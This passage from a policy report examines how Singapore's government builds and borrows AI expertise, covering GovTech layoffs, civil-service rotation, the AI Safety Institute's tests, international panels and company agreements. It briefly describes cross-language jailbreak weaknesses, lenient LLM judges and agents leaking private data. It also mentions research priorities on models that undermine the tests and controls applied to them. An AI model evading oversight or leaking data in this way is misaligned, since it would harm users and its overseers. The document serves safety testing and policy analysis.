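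Since 1994 Singapore has also linked the pay of ministers and top civil servants to the highest private-sector incomes, to avoid losing able people to banks and law firms. Under the formula it adopted in 2012, a new minister earned about S$1.1 million a year. Such pay gives a talented administrator good reason to stay, but it does less to keep an engineer who doesn't want to run a ministry. The British AI institute, by contrast, tops up researchers' pay with an allowance for technical skill.

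Jasmin Lau, the minister in charge of GovTech, rotated through six postings in almost 20 years as a civil servant before entering politics, as she told GovTech staff in *Opening Speech by Minister of State Jasmin Lau at GovTech Townhall* (2026). She averaged about three years in each.

### Where the specialists work

GovTech grew out of an attempt to reverse decades of outsourcing. In 2014 its predecessor hired eight programmers and data scientists to bring critical work back into government, according to *GovTech's restructuring reflects what is expected of agile tech teams* (Tham, 2026). The team had 90 members by October 2015 and later grew to about 300. GovTech opened in 2016 with 1,800 employees and now has about 3,900, of whom roughly 1,600 work inside other agencies. It runs Singpass, the login that 5.5 million people use for public and private services. Its mandate includes building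 the government's skills in data science and AI, but most of its staff build and maintain ordinary software. Smaller specialist AI teams work at GovTech, at the home affairs ministry's science agency and at A*STAR, the main public research agency.

GovTech answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which sets digital policy. MDDI also contains the National AI Group, whose staff work on AI policy and strategy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under the same ministry, both regulates the technology and media industries and helps them grow. Through regular contact with companies, officials in this dual role learn things that a more distant regulator would miss, but the arrangement also carries an obvious risk of regulatory capture.

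The Cyber Security Agency, set up in 2015, is part of the Prime Minister's Office, but MDDI administers it. It can investigate attacks under the Cybersecurity Act of 2018 and impose duties on the owners of computer systems used to run essential services such as power, banking and transport. It has the clearest power of all these bodies to act on a finding that a model can break into networks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and supervisor, has its own powers over banks.

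The AI Safety Institute has no such powers. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre does the technical work with IMDA's help, while IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad. Since October 2022 the centre has had a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The grant also pays for work on data sharing between businesses and for training 100 researchers. It is worth about £29 million (at about S$1.7 to the pound), less than half of what the British institute receives in a single year.

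### What the institute tests

With much less money, the institute has chosen work that the larger ones are less likely to do, much of it on languages. Developers test their models most thoroughly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Malay or Tamil. The institute has translated local safety benchmarks with its Japanese counterpart and tested agents in several languages with an international network of institutes. For the joint tests it used Moonshot, its own open-source testing tool, which is unrelated to the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.

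It worked with Canada's institute to study a problem with the testing method. Testers often use another language model to judge answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. If the judge is more lenient in another language than in English, the model being tested will seem safer in that language than it is. Testers can check for this by giving the judge the same answers in both languages and counting how often its verdict changes.

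The work with South Korea's institute concerns agents that leak data while doing routine tasks. For example, an agent with access to an official's mailbox might move a meeting with a supplier and explain the change by mentioning a colleague's medical leave. This leak happens without an attack, and a test that checks only whether the agent completed the task would miss it. To catch it, testers have to plant sensitive information where the agent will find it, assign an ordinary task, and check everything the agent sends out. They also need to record whether the agent finished the task, because it could avoid leaks simply by refusing to open the mailbox.

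A government that wants agents in its own offices needs this kind of test, and can run it without early access to an unreleased model. But Singapore can't learn how dangerous the next frontier model will be by testing for leaks and weak translations. For that it still depends on what developers and the larger institutes are willing to share. The institute's independence is also hard to judge. University researchers have some distance from ministers, but IMDA leads the institute, helps fund it and promotes the industry whose products the institute tests.

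### From a test to the National AI Council

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced the National AI Council in his budget speech of February 2026 and chairs it himself. According to Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026), the other members are the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, and the ministers for health, digital development, manpower, national development and transport. The council gives strategic direction, commissions national AI projects in chosen industries, and loosens rules and frees up resources to speed adoption. These functions do not include tracking what frontier models can do, although the council would have good reason to track this because it can change regulations.

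Mothership's account mentions no scientific adviser or secretariat, so how a test result would reach the council has to be inferred from how the ministry is organised. It would most likely pass from the university researchers to IMDA, which turns technical work into policy, then to the National AI Group at MDDI, and then to Josephine Teo, the digital minister, who sits on the council. The Cyber Security Agency's warnings probably take a similar path or go straight to the Prime Minister's Office.

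If this is right, technical advice in Singapore reaches the people who can act on it in a few steps. CAISI in Washington had no such route when officials put export controls on a model with little regard to CAISI's tests. The weakness is that nearly all of Singapore's technical advice passes through one ministry, which is also responsible for spreading AI through the economy. A finding that supported delay would have to get past officials whose targets depend on speed. The health and transport ministers have their own specialists, who could object if they heard about the finding in time.

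### The GovTech restructuring

On 15 July 2026 GovTech announced that it would move from managing projects that outside companies deliver to building and running more of its own products. It planned three phases over two years. In the first, 93 officers lost their jobs, and another 38 lost theirs in the second, on 22 October (Koh, 2026, *GovTech retrenches 38 employees in second wave of layoffs*). Retrenchment is rare in Singapore's public service. Tham gives an earlier example from 2005, when computerisation and electronic filing made 120 roles at the tax authority redundant.

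| Outcome | July | October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept or redeployed | 102 | 106 | 208 |
| Retraining, or eligible for it | 110 | 106 | 216 |
| Let go | 93 | 38 | 131 |
| Officers reviewed | 305 | 250 | 555 |

GovTech expects the exercise to affect 7 to 9 per cent of its roles, or about 270 to 350 people. This range more likely counts departures than everyone whose old role is ending, including those who retrain. EconoTimes' *Wong Seeks Wider Government Tech Role as 36 GovTech Officers Leave* (2026) relays a Channel NewsAsia figure of about 300 departures, and AsiaOne's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities; restructured workers will continue to be supported* (2026) describes a cut in headcount of up to 9 per cent. If the range counts only departures, the third phase would remove about 140 to 220 people, more than the first two phases combined. If it also counts those who retrain,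 the first two phases have already reached 347 people, with a third to come. GovTech intends to hire more people than it loses.

GovTech (2026) gave its reasons in a letter to staff from its chairman, Chng Kai Fong. Chng wrote that outside suppliers work well when the government can specify what it wants in advance. But critical systems need constant changes, so the people responsible for them have to be able to design, defend and improve them. Chng named Singpass and the system that distributes shopping vouchers to households as examples. GovTech could have waited for people to leave on their own, but every year of delay would have left critical systems older.

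The state of those systems supports the case for urgency. In *Opening Address by MOS Jasmin Lau at the GovTech Innovation Day*, Lau (2025) said that about a third of government systems will be more than ten years old by 2027, and that many of the engineers who built them have retired.

Chng also wrote that the shift began before the current wave of AI and that AI was not the reason for the cuts. GovTech denied that it was trying to save money. Chng's timing fits the history, since the effort to bring work in-house goes back to 2014. But an earlier start does not rule out Tham's suggestion that AI may have made the change more urgent by letting engineers finish in a night some work that used to take far longer. Neither denial explains why GovTech suddenly needed layoffs for a transition it had managed for years through retraining and natural turnover.

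In parliament on 4 August, Dennis Tan of the opposition Workers' Party asked Lau what skills gap had kept the departing officers from moving into other roles. Lau replied that GovTech had retrained as many people as it could, but that the pace and scale of change had forced it to act, according to AsiaOne's *GovTech layoffs* (2026). According to the written version of the government's answer, from MDDI (2026), GovTech had first decided which roles it would need and then assessed each officer's skills, knowledge of the field and readiness. Project managers who wanted product jobs would need to learn skills such as user-centred design, cybersecurity, and data and cloud technologies.

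MDDI's figures do not suggest that GovTech singled out older or longer-serving staff. Officers in their forties made up 42 per cent of both those leaving and everyone in the first phase. Those leaving had served a median of 5.4 years, compared with 6.0 years for those in retraining. The departing officers received a month's pay for each year of service, up to 25 years, plus another three months' pay, which their union had helped to negotiate. EconoTimes reported that by 30 October, 36 of the 93 had left, 11 of whom had found jobs, and the other 57 were still finishing their projects.

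Lau drew two lessons from the first phase. Departing officers had spent too long in uncertainty, so GovTech would try to shorten the wait. GovTech had also given suppliers the false impression that it would stop using them.

Other civil servants wondered whether they would be next. On 17 July the Public Service Division, which manages the civil service, said that the restructuring reflected GovTech's own needs and was not part of a broader exercise, as Ng (2026) reported in *GovTech restructuring not part of a broad-based exercise across public service*. It added that agencies would restructure on this scale only when their environment, mission or way of working changed fundamentally. That is reassuring for now, but AI could cause such a change in many agencies.

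In November, at GovTech's tenth anniversary dinner, Wong said the aim was a "technologically strong Government", not just a strong technology agency. According to EconoTimes, he said that technologists who join after a policy is settled have to turn complicated rules and exceptions into systems that are hard to build and maintain. He wanted both technologists and policymakers to change how they work. Permanent secretaries had received training by late 2025, and AsiaOne reports that cabinet ministers have since had their own sessions to help them ask better questions about technology.

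### Renewal or loss

Supporters of the restructuring see it as overdue renewal. An agency that mostly supervises contractors can lose the ability to build things itself, and with it the ability to judge whether a contractor's price or explanation is reasonable. Cohen and Levinthal's finding about firms applies directly, since people who do technical work themselves are better at recognising what is valuable in other people's work. On the day the second round became public, GovTech was advertising about 270 posts, including jobs for software engineers, data scientists and product managers. Labour experts cited by the trade publication People Matters see the same shift across the technology sector.

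Critics can point to the local knowledge that the departing officers have. Most of the affected roles are in teams that GovTech stations in other agencies. A project manager who has spent five years inside a ministry may write no code, but knows which rule has an undocumented exception, which database is unreliable, and which official has to approve a change. The finance ministry in the earlier example needed this kind of knowledge, which a new engineer can't get from a handover note.

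When a member of parliament asked how agencies should preserve such knowledge, the minister in charge of the public service replied that retraining, redeployment and support for those leaving would maintain it, but described no specific method (Chan, 2026, *Workforce Transitions in the Public Service*). GovTech pays some officers extra to stay until they have completed a handover, which helps. Keeping or retraining three-quarters of the officers it reviewed helps more, provided the retrained officers return to ministries they know.

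GovTech's layoffs also make recruitment harder. Governments rarely match what technology companies pay, and job security has been part of what they offer instead. The layoffs make that offer less convincing to the engineers GovTech now wants to hire.

For ordinary software, the renewal argument is stronger on balance. GovTech has lost about 3 per cent of its staff so far and is retraining more people than it lets go. For understanding frontier AI, the restructuring matters less than either side implies. Software engineers can read a test report more critically than contract managers can, but they do not learn to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities by building a voucher system. MDDI will judge the exercise by how well it supports officers, whether GovTech gains the skills it needs, and whether digital services improve. The exercise could meet all three criteria without improving the advice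 ministers get about AI.

### Learning by using

Officials can also build understanding by using AI themselves. *The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 report by Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, argued for wider use in the American federal government. Companies are adopting AI faster than government, and the gap is likely to matter more as models improve. A government that falls behind will struggle to oversee organisations with better tools, and may have to adopt AI in a hurry during a crisis, when mistakes are most likely. Officials with years of practice should also be better judges of what AI can do. Because careless adoption is dangerous too, the report puts much of its emphasis on groundwork such as technical hiring, better procurement and modern infrastructure.

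Singapore is a good place to test the argument about learning, because its officials have had a government chatbot, Pair, for several years. In its May 2026 strategy update, the government reported that more than 80 per cent of public officers had used Pair and that over 73,000 used it each month. That is about half the public service, and roughly six in ten of those who had tried it. Officers had also created more than 31,000 custom bots on another platform, AIBots, for work such as budgeting and procurement.

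These figures show that adoption is wide, but they are little evidence of what officials have learned. Someone who drafts letters with Pair will soon discover that it can misread a circular or invent a reference, which is useful to know, but will learn almost nothing about whether a frontier model can attack payment software. Everyday use may even mislead officials, since one who has watched a chatbot get a leave calculation wrong may find it hard to believe a report that a model released the same month can break into a company's network.

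Officers seem to learn more from building tools with AI than from using them. The agency that registers companies built a system called CLAIR to scan financial statements for possible disclosure problems. Its team found that, because the model was unpredictable, they had to measure consistency and compliance with regulations as well as accuracy. Professional evaluators run repeated attempts for much the same reason. At the Land Transport Authority, a tool called SHERLOCK cut the time needed to report on a system's security weaknesses from two weeks to a day. Officers who worked on it have seen how fast AI can change security work, which would help them take a warning about automated attacks seriously. The government has supported over 60 such prototypes, but the examples it gives are all successes, and teams that gave up on a project may have learned just as much.

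Lau has doubts about some of the AI use counted in the adoption figures. In her speech to GovTech staff, she worried about officers who use AI by reflex because their bosses want to see it, and who stop questioning the output. Such use would weaken the judgement it is supposed to build. The ministry planned to open an Institute of Digital Government in the third quarter of 2026, with more advanced courses to follow the compulsory one on AI literacy. These courses can teach people to check an answer, but managers who count how many workflows include AI will discourage checking.

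Security rules also limit what officials can learn. In July 2026 the Workers' Party asked whether the government had tightened its rules on putting official data into chatbots. Teo replied that the approach the government had explained in January 2024 still applied, with stronger safeguards for more sensitive data, according to the Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions* (2026). The approach is sensible, but it may give officers who handle the most sensitive subjects the least practice with the best models.

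Trials of AI agents could teach officials more, because an agent acts on its own, for example by sending emails or updating records. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, told parliament in October 2026 that the government was running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly and was strengthening its rules to take account of them. Because one ministry oversees both, lessons from the trials can more easily shape the rules. How much anyone learns will depend on whether the trials record failures as carefully as savings. The trials could use the method from the AI Safety Institute's leakage tests with South Korea, and the results from real offices would give other governments evidence they could use.

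The adoption argument is therefore stronger for judgements about officials' own work than for judgements about frontier models. Officials who use AI get better at telling where it will save them time and where it will go wrong, but to judge the risks of a frontier model they need evaluations, or colleagues who run them.

### What rotation gains and loses

The main argument for generalists is that they help ministries coordinate. An officer who has worked in the finance and health ministries can see that a report about payment software also matters to hospitals. Rotation also gives some protection against capture by industry, since nobody deals with the same companies for very long. It protects less when officers move between bodies with similar goals. Chng, for instance, used to run the Economic Development Board, which attracts multinational companies to Singapore. This doesn't mean he is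 captured, but the job gave him experience in courting firms rather than restraining them.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed a strength and a gap in this coordination. GovTech quickly built TraceTogether, a national contact-tracing system, and a minister assured the public in June 2020 that the government would use its data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary law on criminal investigations. The minister admitted that he had not thought of that law when he gave the assurance. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. The engineers had built what the government asked for, and other officials knew the law well, but nobody combined their knowledge before the minister spoke.

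Singapore inherited the generalist tradition from Britain, where it has been controversial for decades. In 1968 the Fulton Committee, which reviewed the British civil service, criticised its reliance on the "amateur" and called for more specialists in senior posts. The criticism applies more strongly to frontier AI, because the technology would change greatly during an official's three-year posting, and the official would then hand over to someone new to the subject.

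Deep expertise remains valuable in AI even though facts about the field go out of date quickly, because specialists keep the ability to judge evidence. They can notice, for example, that a test budget was too small or that a model may have recognised the test. This ability takes years to build and does not become obsolete with each new model release. Without it, a senior generalist has to accept a specialist's summary on trust and can't tell a cautious expert from a timid one.

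Lau, who has experienced the other drawback of rotation, told GovTech staff how demoralising it is "when strategy changes with the wind depending on who comes in". In her 2025 speech she had also said that Singapore was good at learning about new technologies and investing in them, but not very good at getting the most out of them. Zahra and George would describe this as high potential capacity and weaker realised capacity. Rotation probably contributes to the difference, because an officer who starts a difficult change has often moved on before it is finished.

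Rotation gives Singapore an advantage that Washington lacks, so rather than abandon it, Singapore would do better to exempt a small number of AI posts, let people stay in them for six or eight years, and pay and promote those people as well as administrators who move. Wong's call for earlier cooperation will have more effect if some of the technologists involved are senior enough to tell a permanent secretary that a policy won't work.

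## Outside experts: secondments, scientific panels and company partnerships

Even with a few long-term AI posts, Singapore would have too few specialists to follow every frontier model. Most governments are in the same position, so they rely on outside experts. Agencies bring in technologists for short postings, scientific panels write reports for many governments, AI institutes in different countries share the work of testing, and ministries sign agreements with the companies that build the models.

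| Source of expertise | Who chooses the experts | What the experts see | How fast they answer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short postings | The host agency | Its systems and problems, from the inside | Within days, once they have started | The agency |
| Scientific panels | A chair and governments, or the UN General Assembly | Published research, plus what developers volunteer | About once a year | Sponsoring governments or the UN |
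| Joint work by institutes | Each institute | The models under test and each other's methods | Within months | Each government, for its own staff |
| Company agreements | The company | Its unreleased models and internal results | Within hours, if the company wishes | Mostly the company, which also hopes to sell |

Governments keep signing agreements with AI companies, despite the conflict of interest, because the experts who see the most of AI development and could answer questions fastest work there.

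### Short postings

Singapore announced its Smart Nation Fellowship in 2016. According to MDDI's *New Smart Nation Fellowship Programme*, the government wanted to recruit Singaporeans who worked for technology companies overseas, as well as people from companies and universities at home. The Nation's *S'pore launches Smart Nation Fellowship Programme to tap expertise overseas* reported that it hoped to appoint four to eight fellows in the first year and pay each a stipend. Fellows would spend three to six months with the in-house programming team from which GovTech grew.

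GovTech's *Smart Nation Fellowship Programme* lists AI, blockchain and app development among the fields it recruits from. Fellows can now stay for up to a year or advise part-time, and may propose their own projects or choose from GovTech's list. GovTech pairs them with experienced officials who help them through procurement and the other "irritants of working in a bureaucracy", according to GovInsider's *How a growth mindset helps Singapore's GovTech agency stay ahead*. The pairing is probably the most valuable part, because working together shows officials how engineers approach a problem and helps engineers understand why the ministry hasn't already solved it.

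The fellowship exists to build digital services, but the same terms would suit a model evaluator who sat with the bank supervisors for six months and helped them read test reports. The finance ministry in the earlier example lacked roughly this kind of help. The drawbacks are that the fellow would leave just as the supervisors had learned what to ask, and that a fellow on leave from a developer would be going back to it. An agency can keep that person away from decisions about the developer, but those are the decisions the fellow knows most about.

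### Scientific panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the British summit of 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and takes the lead in choosing its writers, while governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that 29 national governments back the report. The writers rely mainly on published research, so for unreleased models they know only what the developers choose to tell them.

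The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposed them after an open call and the General Assembly appointed them, with Singapore having the same vote as China or the United States. The panel reports once a year and has no mandate to tell governments what to do. Because every state has a say, its findings should be harder to dismiss as the views of Western countries or industry, but more governments can also object to a nominee or a topic.

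A small state can learn a great deal from these panels by reading their reports. But the panels work slowly and know little about local conditions. The February 2026 estimate of how long AI agents could work on their own was badly out of date by December, although Bengio's team has also published shorter updates between editions. No international panel will find out which Singaporean banks run a particular piece of software.

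### Joint work among institutes

National institutes can divide up work that none of them could do well alone. In November 2024 Singapore and Britain agreed to cooperate on research, standards, safety testing and exchanges between their institutes. The international network of institutes then had ten countries and the European Union as members, according to Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. In May 2025 Singapore signed a joint statement with France's institute.

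Singapore helped lead the network's testing work. It published the results of a joint exercise with Japan that covered ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and five kinds of harm, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* (February 2025). Sharing the work helps because few institutes employ people who can judge whether a model's answer in Kiswahili is dangerous.

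IMDA has also used outsiders as testers. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. In a 2026 challenge, participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks. The applications behaved inconsistently and protected data inadequately across languages, according to a summary on the Singapore institute's resources page.

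Each government pays its own staff, and each institute learns how the others work. The institutes share methods most easily. One that tests an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer probably cannot pass the results to a dozen foreign partners, even friendly ones.

### Singapore as a host

Singapore can also bring outside experts to the country. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries at the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a document on where safety research should go. According to the document, a committee of eight academics from universities in the United States, Canada, China and Singapore wrote a consultation draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic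 and the British institute. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and after several rounds of revision the final version kept the points that had broad agreement.

The 2025 document groups research topics without ranking them. Risk assessment covers measuring what a system can do and what harm might follow. Development covers specifying, building and verifying a trustworthy system, and control covers monitoring and intervening once a system is in use. Without a ranking, the document would be little help to a research funder with money for only two projects, but an unranked list is much easier to agree on.

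The second exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026, brought together over 100 participants from 13 countries. The 2026 Consensus, published in July, sets priorities, which its predecessor avoided doing. It adds the resilience of society as a fourth area, because efforts to prevent harm have not kept up with incidents. It also names three critical problems: growing misuse, open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) that are nearly as capable as closed ones, and models that can undermine the tests and controls people apply to them. For each area of policy, such as cyber misuse or child safety, it lists the most urgent research. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

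Few other meetings have Chinese and American researchers revising the same text. Four of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee work at Chinese universities or research institutes, and the contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Huawei and Alibaba. Singapore's officials get two days to question people they would otherwise have to visit one by one. The host also has some say over the agenda. Three months before the meeting, Teo, the digital minister, predicted that multi-agent systems would feature prominently. They did, although anyone following the field could have made the same prediction.

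The document includes only points with broad agreement and leaves policy research out of scope, so readers will not learn from it which experts think developers should slow down. Its contributors come from a range of countries but are not representative, since most work in Singapore, China, North America or Europe and only a handful are from India, Africa or the Middle East. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that a few rich states and large companies set the terms of AI governance and that poorer countries have to adapt to them. Meeting in Asia changes this a little, but the companies and universities with the most influence elsewhere are also well represented in Singapore.

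Ministers are the other intended audience. In May 2025 the government planned to use the first Consensus as the foundation for a ministerial roundtable on digital trust at Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology conference, according to TechNode Global. In MDDI's *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Teo advised starting with dangers that Southeast Asian governments already face, such as sexual images made with AI and cyberattacks, because her fellow ministers will lose interest if the discussion feels too theoretical. That is good advice for a roundtable, but it means ministers may never discuss loss of control, which the Consensus covers at length.

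Most civil servants in the region never attend such meetings. Non-profit groups try to reach them with training. AI Safety Asia, which had a contributor to the 2026 Consensus, runs courses on AI governance for officials. A course can give an official in Jakarta or Manila enough background to read the International AI Safety Report. These groups have their own views, so officials should ask who funds a free course, as they would if a company offered it.

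### Learning from firms that deploy AI

Banks and hospitals know things about AI that neither scientists nor developers do, because they have used it and seen where it goes wrong. Teo said in 2025 that the private sector knew "a lot more" than the government about which uses of AI would find a market. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started a pilot that February to learn from these firms. The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

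The sandbox matches a firm that uses generative AI in a real product with a company that specialises in testing, and they have to decide what to test and how. If a hospital wants AI to summarise patients' records, for example, a general benchmark will not show whether a summary leaves out an allergy. The testers need real or realistic records, a doctor's judgement of which omissions matter, and a way to apply that judgement to thousands of summaries. IMDA can see which of these steps proved difficult and write its guidance accordingly.

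By May 2026 the sandbox had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, including some AI agents, according to *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026). A little over two applications per sector is enough to show what kinds of problem arise, but too few to estimate how common they are. Firms also volunteer, so the most careless ones are unlikely to take part. The foundation planned to use what it had learned to accredit testing companies, starting in the third quarter of 2026.

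Of the ways Singapore borrows expertise, the sandbox comes closest to connecting a general fact about AI to a particular business, which is the step where the finance ministry struggled. Its findings concern finished products built on existing models, so they are of little use for predicting what the next frontier model will be able to do.

### The agreements of 2026

The day after the scientific exchange ended, the government announced agreements with Google and OpenAI at Asia Tech x Singapore. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) also lists the chipmaker Nvidia as a partner. Agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic followed in June and October.

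| Company | What the state gains | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Training for scientists, trials of AI agents, research on safety benchmarks | Its tools in schools and research agencies, and a part in writing advice on agents |
| OpenAI | More than S$300 million of investment and a laboratory with over 200 roles | Engineers working beside customers in finance, health and public services |
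| Microsoft | Shared testing methods and a study of how governments could get access to models | A part in shaping access terms that may later apply to it |
| Anthropic | Technical exchanges on testing and on responding to incidents | Closer ties with a government that already uses its products |

The Google agreement is mostly about adoption. Google DeepMind will train local researchers to use AI agents for science, and A*STAR plans to give its staff AI tools on Google's cloud. Teachers from primary school to junior college already have Google's AI features. A smaller part of the agreement bears on understanding AI. Google, the Cyber Security Agency, GovTech and IMDA ran trials of agents that operate a computer as a person would, for tasks such as testing software and applying for social assistance, and wrote a joint white paper on the results, as MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership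 to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) explains.

OpenAI's commitment is about six times the grant that Singapore's AI Safety Institute shares with other projects, but OpenAI is spending the money on its own expansion. MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) lists three areas of cooperation (applied AI, talent and wider access to AI tools), none of which is testing OpenAI's models.

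Microsoft's agreement focuses much more on safety. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. IMDA and Microsoft agreed to develop tests together, share research findings and write a white paper on how governments and the operators of essential infrastructure could get access to frontier models. According to TechNode Global, the paper will cover what governments need and what model providers have to consider. IMDA told the Straits Times that earlier access would help trusted partners strengthen their defences. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that IMDA also acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though it sells access to the models of the first two. Microsoft therefore cannot, on its own,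 give Singapore early access to the models that prompted the study.

Anthropic could give Singapore priority access to its unreleased models but has not. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company's head of policy for the region confirmed this on the day it signed its agreement with Singapore, adding that organisations there can apply to its programme for verified cybersecurity users like anyone else. The British institute, by contrast, tests some models before release. *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* (ITPro) reports that CAISI's agreement with Microsoft covers adversarial testing and shared datasets. Koh also quotes Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann, who said that when the company trains a new model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". If so, even the best-informed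 outside experts can't simply tell Singapore what a new model can do.

### Do the agreements lead to capture?

Critics of such agreements often speak of capture as if signing one were proof of it. Officials can work closely with a company without adopting its interests or outlook, and the claim that they will do so rests on four premises:

1. The company wants decisions from the state that may not serve the public.
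2. Officials depend on the company for something they cannot easily get elsewhere.
3. This dependence changes what officials conclude, or what they are willing to say.
4. Nobody outside the relationship notices and corrects the result.

The companies' interests clearly differ from the public's. Google sells agents, and the white paper it wrote with three public bodies recommends how agents should operate. One of those bodies, the Cyber Security Agency, can impose duties on power companies and banks that may want to use agents. Microsoft sells cloud services to governments and infrastructure operators, and would benefit if access to frontier models ran through platforms like its own. These interests matter even if both companies act in good faith, because their staff will know more about the drawbacks of a strict rule than about those of a lax one.

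Singapore depends on these companies more for some things than for others. It can buy ordinary AI tools from several suppliers, and its agreements with rival companies give it some bargaining power. But switching is hard once teachers have planned lessons or programmers have built their routines around one company's software. More than 1,500 GovTech officers, about four in ten of the agency's staff, use Anthropic's coding tool. Information about unreleased models is even harder to replace, since only the developer has it. Having several suppliers protects the state against one company's particular interests, such as a preference for its own cloud, but not on questions where all the companies agree, such as whether government testers should be able to delay a release.

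On present evidence, the weakest premise is that dependence has changed what Singapore's officials conclude. Teo argues, much as companies do, that badly targeted rules can slow innovation and give citizens a false promise of safety. She may have absorbed the industry's outlook or accepted a sound argument, and an outsider cannot tell which from the argument alone. A better test is whether the government takes decisions that companies dislike. It has done so with online platforms, which now have a legal duty to remove harmful images after notification, although they said they were not responsible for making them. It has not yet imposed a comparable duty on the developers of frontier models. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and Senior Minister K. Shanmugam have called for an independent global body to govern AI and for prompt sharing of information about incidents, but such calls require little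 of the government.

The 2026 Consensus offers a little evidence against capture. Company staff helped to write it and IMDA organised the process, yet it states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. Companies were also not the only influence on the meeting. One of its supporters was the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

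Safeguards determine whether anyone would notice and correct a captured decision, and disclosure is the easiest to put in place. The Australian Government (2026) has published the terms of its agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft online, so a member of parliament can check what each side intends to do. Singapore's press releases describe the cooperation in some detail, but they are summaries whose contents ministers and companies choose. If IMDA also published the comments it received on its joint white papers, and its reasons for rejecting some of them, readers could see where Google or Microsoft had got its way.

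In-house checking is more useful, but only where the state can do it. The Singapore institute can test whether a released model leaks data and compare the result with the developer's claims, but it cannot check claims about a model it has no access to. IMDA, which leads the institute, also signed the agreement with Microsoft, so it would be checking its own partner. Google and Microsoft were founding premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, which will accredit the country's testing firms.

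The state has a financial interest as well. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, first put money into Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. This creates a conflict of interest even if the company has not won over any official, because the reserves gain when the company does well. The government says it does not direct GIC's individual investments, and MDDI has no part in them. Even so, a minister explaining a decision about Anthropic to parliament would be wise to volunteer that GIC holds a stake.

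Together, the premises imply a serious risk of capture in narrow technical matters, such as the terms of access to models and the rules for agents, where a company helps write the first draft and few outsiders read it. They give much less reason to think that companies control Singapore's AI policy as a whole.

### How much expertise has to stay inside

The usual remedy is to keep some expertise in the civil service so that officials can judge the expertise the state borrows. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity supports this. Suppose Microsoft's white paper proposed that government testers get each new model two weeks before release, through a cloud platform and with the safeguards on. An official with no background in testing would think the offer generous, while one who had run evaluations would ask for a version without safeguards and want to know who pays for long test runs.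 The same knowledge also helps officials decide, earlier on, which expert to ask and what to ask about.

The argument has limits that its supporters tend to leave out. People without medical training choose surgeons sensibly by looking at their record, asking for a second opinion and checking who profits from the operation. A ministry can do the same with AI experts, and can also ask a developer, its competitor and an academic critic the same question and look at where they disagree. Insiders have blind spots too, especially if they learned their trade at the companies they now assess, as many of the British institute's leaders did. Research on firms also doesn't show how many experts a ministry needs, which could be five good evaluators whom ministers listen to or more than fifty.

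Teo has compared AI with aviation, saying that Singapore makes no airliners but has to care how Boeing and Airbus build them because it runs a large air hub. The comparison is helpful partly because the two cases differ in who supplies the expertise. A country that imports aircraft relies for most of its expertise on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country, which has a legal right to inspect the design and refuse approval. No British or American body has such power over a frontier model, so Singapore relies on AI expertise from institutes that depend on the developers' consent, or from the developers themselves.

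Relying on a strong foreign regulator can also fail. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, Singapore's aviation authority suspended all flights of the model in and out of the country a day before the American regulator grounded it. The crashes were enough evidence to act on, even though the authority had not found the fault in the flight-control software. This suggests that a state can overrule the experts it relies on without matching their expertise. But officials who want to act on a dangerous AI model before it does harm will have to judge much less obvious signs.

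## How parliaments follow AI

The evaluators, fellows and company contacts who help a government understand AI nearly all work for the executive. A member of parliament (MP) who wants to know whether ministers have interpreted the evidence correctly usually has to ask those ministers. Parliament votes on the government's bills and budgets and is supposed to notice its mistakes, so it needs some knowledge of AI that ministers do not control.

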